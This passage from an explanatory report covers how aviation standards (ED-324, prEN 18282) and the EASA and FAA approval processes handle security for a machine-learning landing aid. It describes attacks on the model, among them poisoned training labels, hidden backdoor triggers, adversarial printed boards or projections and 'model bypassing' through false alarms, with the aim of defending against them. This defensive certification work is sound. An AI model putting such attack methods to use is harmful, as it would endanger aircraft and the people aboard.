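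According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, up to airborne level C, ground software level SWAL 2 or AL 3. The airborne limit matches EASA's, but the ground limit is one level higher than the concept paper allows. The supplier of a SWAL 2 air traffic tool could therefore follow the whole standard and still not have its application accepted by EASA.

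In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) objected that the committee was covering unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. The AIA's cybersecurity subcommittee, led by people from GE Aerospace and Boeing, wanted the first issue to cover protection of the training environment and deployed models. It warned that without such guidance, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and authorities could not then approve them.

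Besides poisoning, the AIA described "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that keep the model from running. For example, an attacker could provoke a false alarm that switches the landing aid to a weaker backup. A standard that covers only the model's performance would miss this attack, because the model makes no error.

The committee agreed to work on information security, but not by the requested deadline. In July 2025, 17 months after the objection, WG-114 approved a new subgroup on the subject. The following month, SAE International and EUROCAE listed security as out of scope for the first issue. The subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to start with a gap analysis. The slides do not mention the AIA, so its paper may not have prompted the new subgroup.

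In October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 and a report on information security concerns as separate drafts. The security document has the prefix ER, which EUROCAE gives to reports, and its title describes it as an "assessment" of concerns. Such a report could list threats for the landing aid's developer to consider, but it would probably not contain objectives that an applicant can claim to have met.

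There is a reasonable case for keeping security in a separate standard. Aviation has long had separate standards for software errors (DO-178) and attacks (DO-326A), and engineers apply both to the same product. A committee of machine-learning specialists might also write poor security requirements, and waiting for good ones would have delayed its standard further.

Existing standards cover attacks on training data less well. ED-324 covers how developers collect and label data but not deliberate tampering, while the security standards focus on protecting the product and its perimeter. Neither covers a contractor who deliberately shifts the labels for 50 runway corners, and the AIA was right to point out this gap. Its warning that approval might be impossible was too strong, because authorities can agree with an individual applicant on suitable evidence even without a standard.

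In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after answering about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and holding a second ballot in March. EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for both ED-324 and the security report. That date may just mean some time in 2026, because the same page gives 31 December for two older reports that the committee's slides date to April and mid-December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early users of the standard may have to do without them.

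After publication, each authority still has to recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance there. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, include the whole path from model to installed constituent, and reflect practice on a wide range of projects. EASA also worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking.

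### A general European standard on AI security

Another draft standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), covers attacks in much more detail. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are writing it to support Article 15 of the AI Act in all industries. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027.

The draft follows the same path as IS-01 to IS-03 but divides it more finely. The developer identifies assets, weaknesses, threats and risks, chooses measures, and tests them. For each of the five problems in Article 15, there are separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it, which gives 25 combinations. For poisoned labels, the landing aid's developer might fill five of these as follows:

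- Prevent: two people approve every label change.
- Detect: software compares the labels with the surveyed position of the runway.
- Respond: the team quarantines every image from the suspect contractor.
- Resolve: the team corrects the labels and retrains the network.
- Control: the comparison with the instrument landing system limits the harm if a false label gets through.

A developer who answers IS-02 with a list of preventive measures could use this structure to find gaps in the list. The testing clauses are also more specific than IS-03. They cover poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-teaming, and include acceptance criteria and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

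CEN-CENELEC accept that some techniques may not be achievable for every kind of system. A developer may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility suits the landing aid, because STRIP, the test for hidden triggers, does not work on it without changes. It also means that a reviewer would learn little from a claim to follow the standard without reading the justifications.

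The draft leaves out conventional security, such as the protection of servers and signing keys, so it could add to AMC 20-42 but not replace it. Its legal benefit would also be limited in aviation. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU has not cited this one, and the presumption would concern Article 15, which does not apply directly to the landing aid. The developer could still offer the draft to EASA as a source of good practice, and should record which version it used.

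### The United States

In place of a rule like CS 25.1319, the FAA uses special conditions based on a policy called PS-AIR 21.16-02. When the AIA wrote its paper in February 2024, it expected formal rules that year. The FAA proposed them in August 2024 for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but had not completed them by June 2026. The proposal covers electronic attacks on aircraft systems in general, so the final rule would not settle the question of training data.

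The FAA's plan for machine learning is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The AIA found that a draft did not specifically address cybersecurity. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the published version's seven guiding principles, which include working within the existing aviation system, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. None is about attacks. A developer can infer that existing security processes apply, because the FAA wants to use them wherever they are adequate, but the principles don't help in deciding whether those processes are adequate for a neural network.

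The FAA agrees on evidence through issue papers instead of general rules. Each issue paper records a novel certification question and how the applicant will settle it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins used this process for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted a white paper covering the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out an acceptable method of compliance.

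The Collins project shows that an applicant can obtain agreement without a finished standard, but it is a limited precedent for the landing aid. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and a pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion with little consequence. A pilot using the landing aid is close to the ground and has less time to disregard a poor output. The account of the Collins project also does not cover evidence of protection against attack.

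The FAA's reservation about ED-324 differs from EASA's. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how a model is developed and too little on the finished model. It has described six characteristics on which applicants should base their requirements: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data.

Examining the finished model helps security because a clean development record cannot rule out a backdoor. But two of the definitions don't fit attacks well. The FAA calls a model's output "intended behaviour" if the input is within the operational design domain. A printed board can cause a false position while altitude, weather and contrast stay within their limits, so the false position would count as intended.

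Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input is disturbed. A developer who measures it with random noise could report a very small number, but a deliberate attack might change the output far more. The requirement for the landing aid should therefore state that testers will search for the worst disturbance within a given limit.

### What to agree with the authority

EASA handles early AI projects through special conditions and certification review items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's issue papers. It bases them on the concept paper, so otherwise voluntary objectives can become conditions of approval for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warnings and traffic detection as the likely first uses. These precedents may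 help the landing aid's developer only a little, because the authority and the applicant usually keep their detailed agreements private.

The developer should raise at least the following matters before it begins to collect data. The proposals in the last column are illustrations.

| Matter | What existing texts leave open | What the developer could propose |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the security objectives | Whether IS-01 to IS-03 become conditions of approval | Treat all three as conditions, and add pre-trained components to IS-01 |
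| Deceptive objects | Whether a rule on electronic attacks covers a board or a projector | Assess both as though the rule covered them |
| Training data | How far the security assessment extends beyond the aircraft | Include the labelling contractor, the image archive and the training computers |
| Assurance level | Which parts of the aircraft can reduce the level the network needs | Independent height warning, and no guidance below 300 feet |
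| Attack tests | How strong the attackers should be, and what result is acceptable | Testers who have the weights, and a maximum undetected error of 5 metres |
| Retraining | Whether a new model is a minor or major change | Treat it as major, with an agreed list of attacks to repeat |

The attack tests need the earliest agreement because they are expensive to repeat. If the developer spent 40 working days testing boards in daylight and the authority then decided that projections at dusk were equally plausible, the testers would need new equipment and flights, and the network might need retraining before the new tests. Agreeing on a list of attacks beforehand avoids this, provided the list also states what would reopen it, such as a newly published method that works on similar networks.

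Under the EU's certification rules, the specifications in force on the application date normally apply to a project for three years, or five for large aeroplanes and large rotorcraft. An applicant who files in late 2026 might therefore finish under conditions agreed with EASA, even if the AI specifications become final before then. The developer should still compare its evidence with each new draft. A project that overruns its period may have to meet the newer text, and a later version of the landing aid probably will.

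To sell the landing aid in the United States, the developer must settle the same matters with the FAA. EASA and the FAA have an agreement that lets each rely on the other's findings, but neither has an AI security standard that the other could recognise. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and, until the two approaches converge, components modular enough to meet whichever authority's demand is stricter. The landing aid's developer could use one set of attack results in two compliance documents. One would follow EASA's objectives from data to installed model, and the other would show how the finished model meets requirements based on the FAA's six characteristics.
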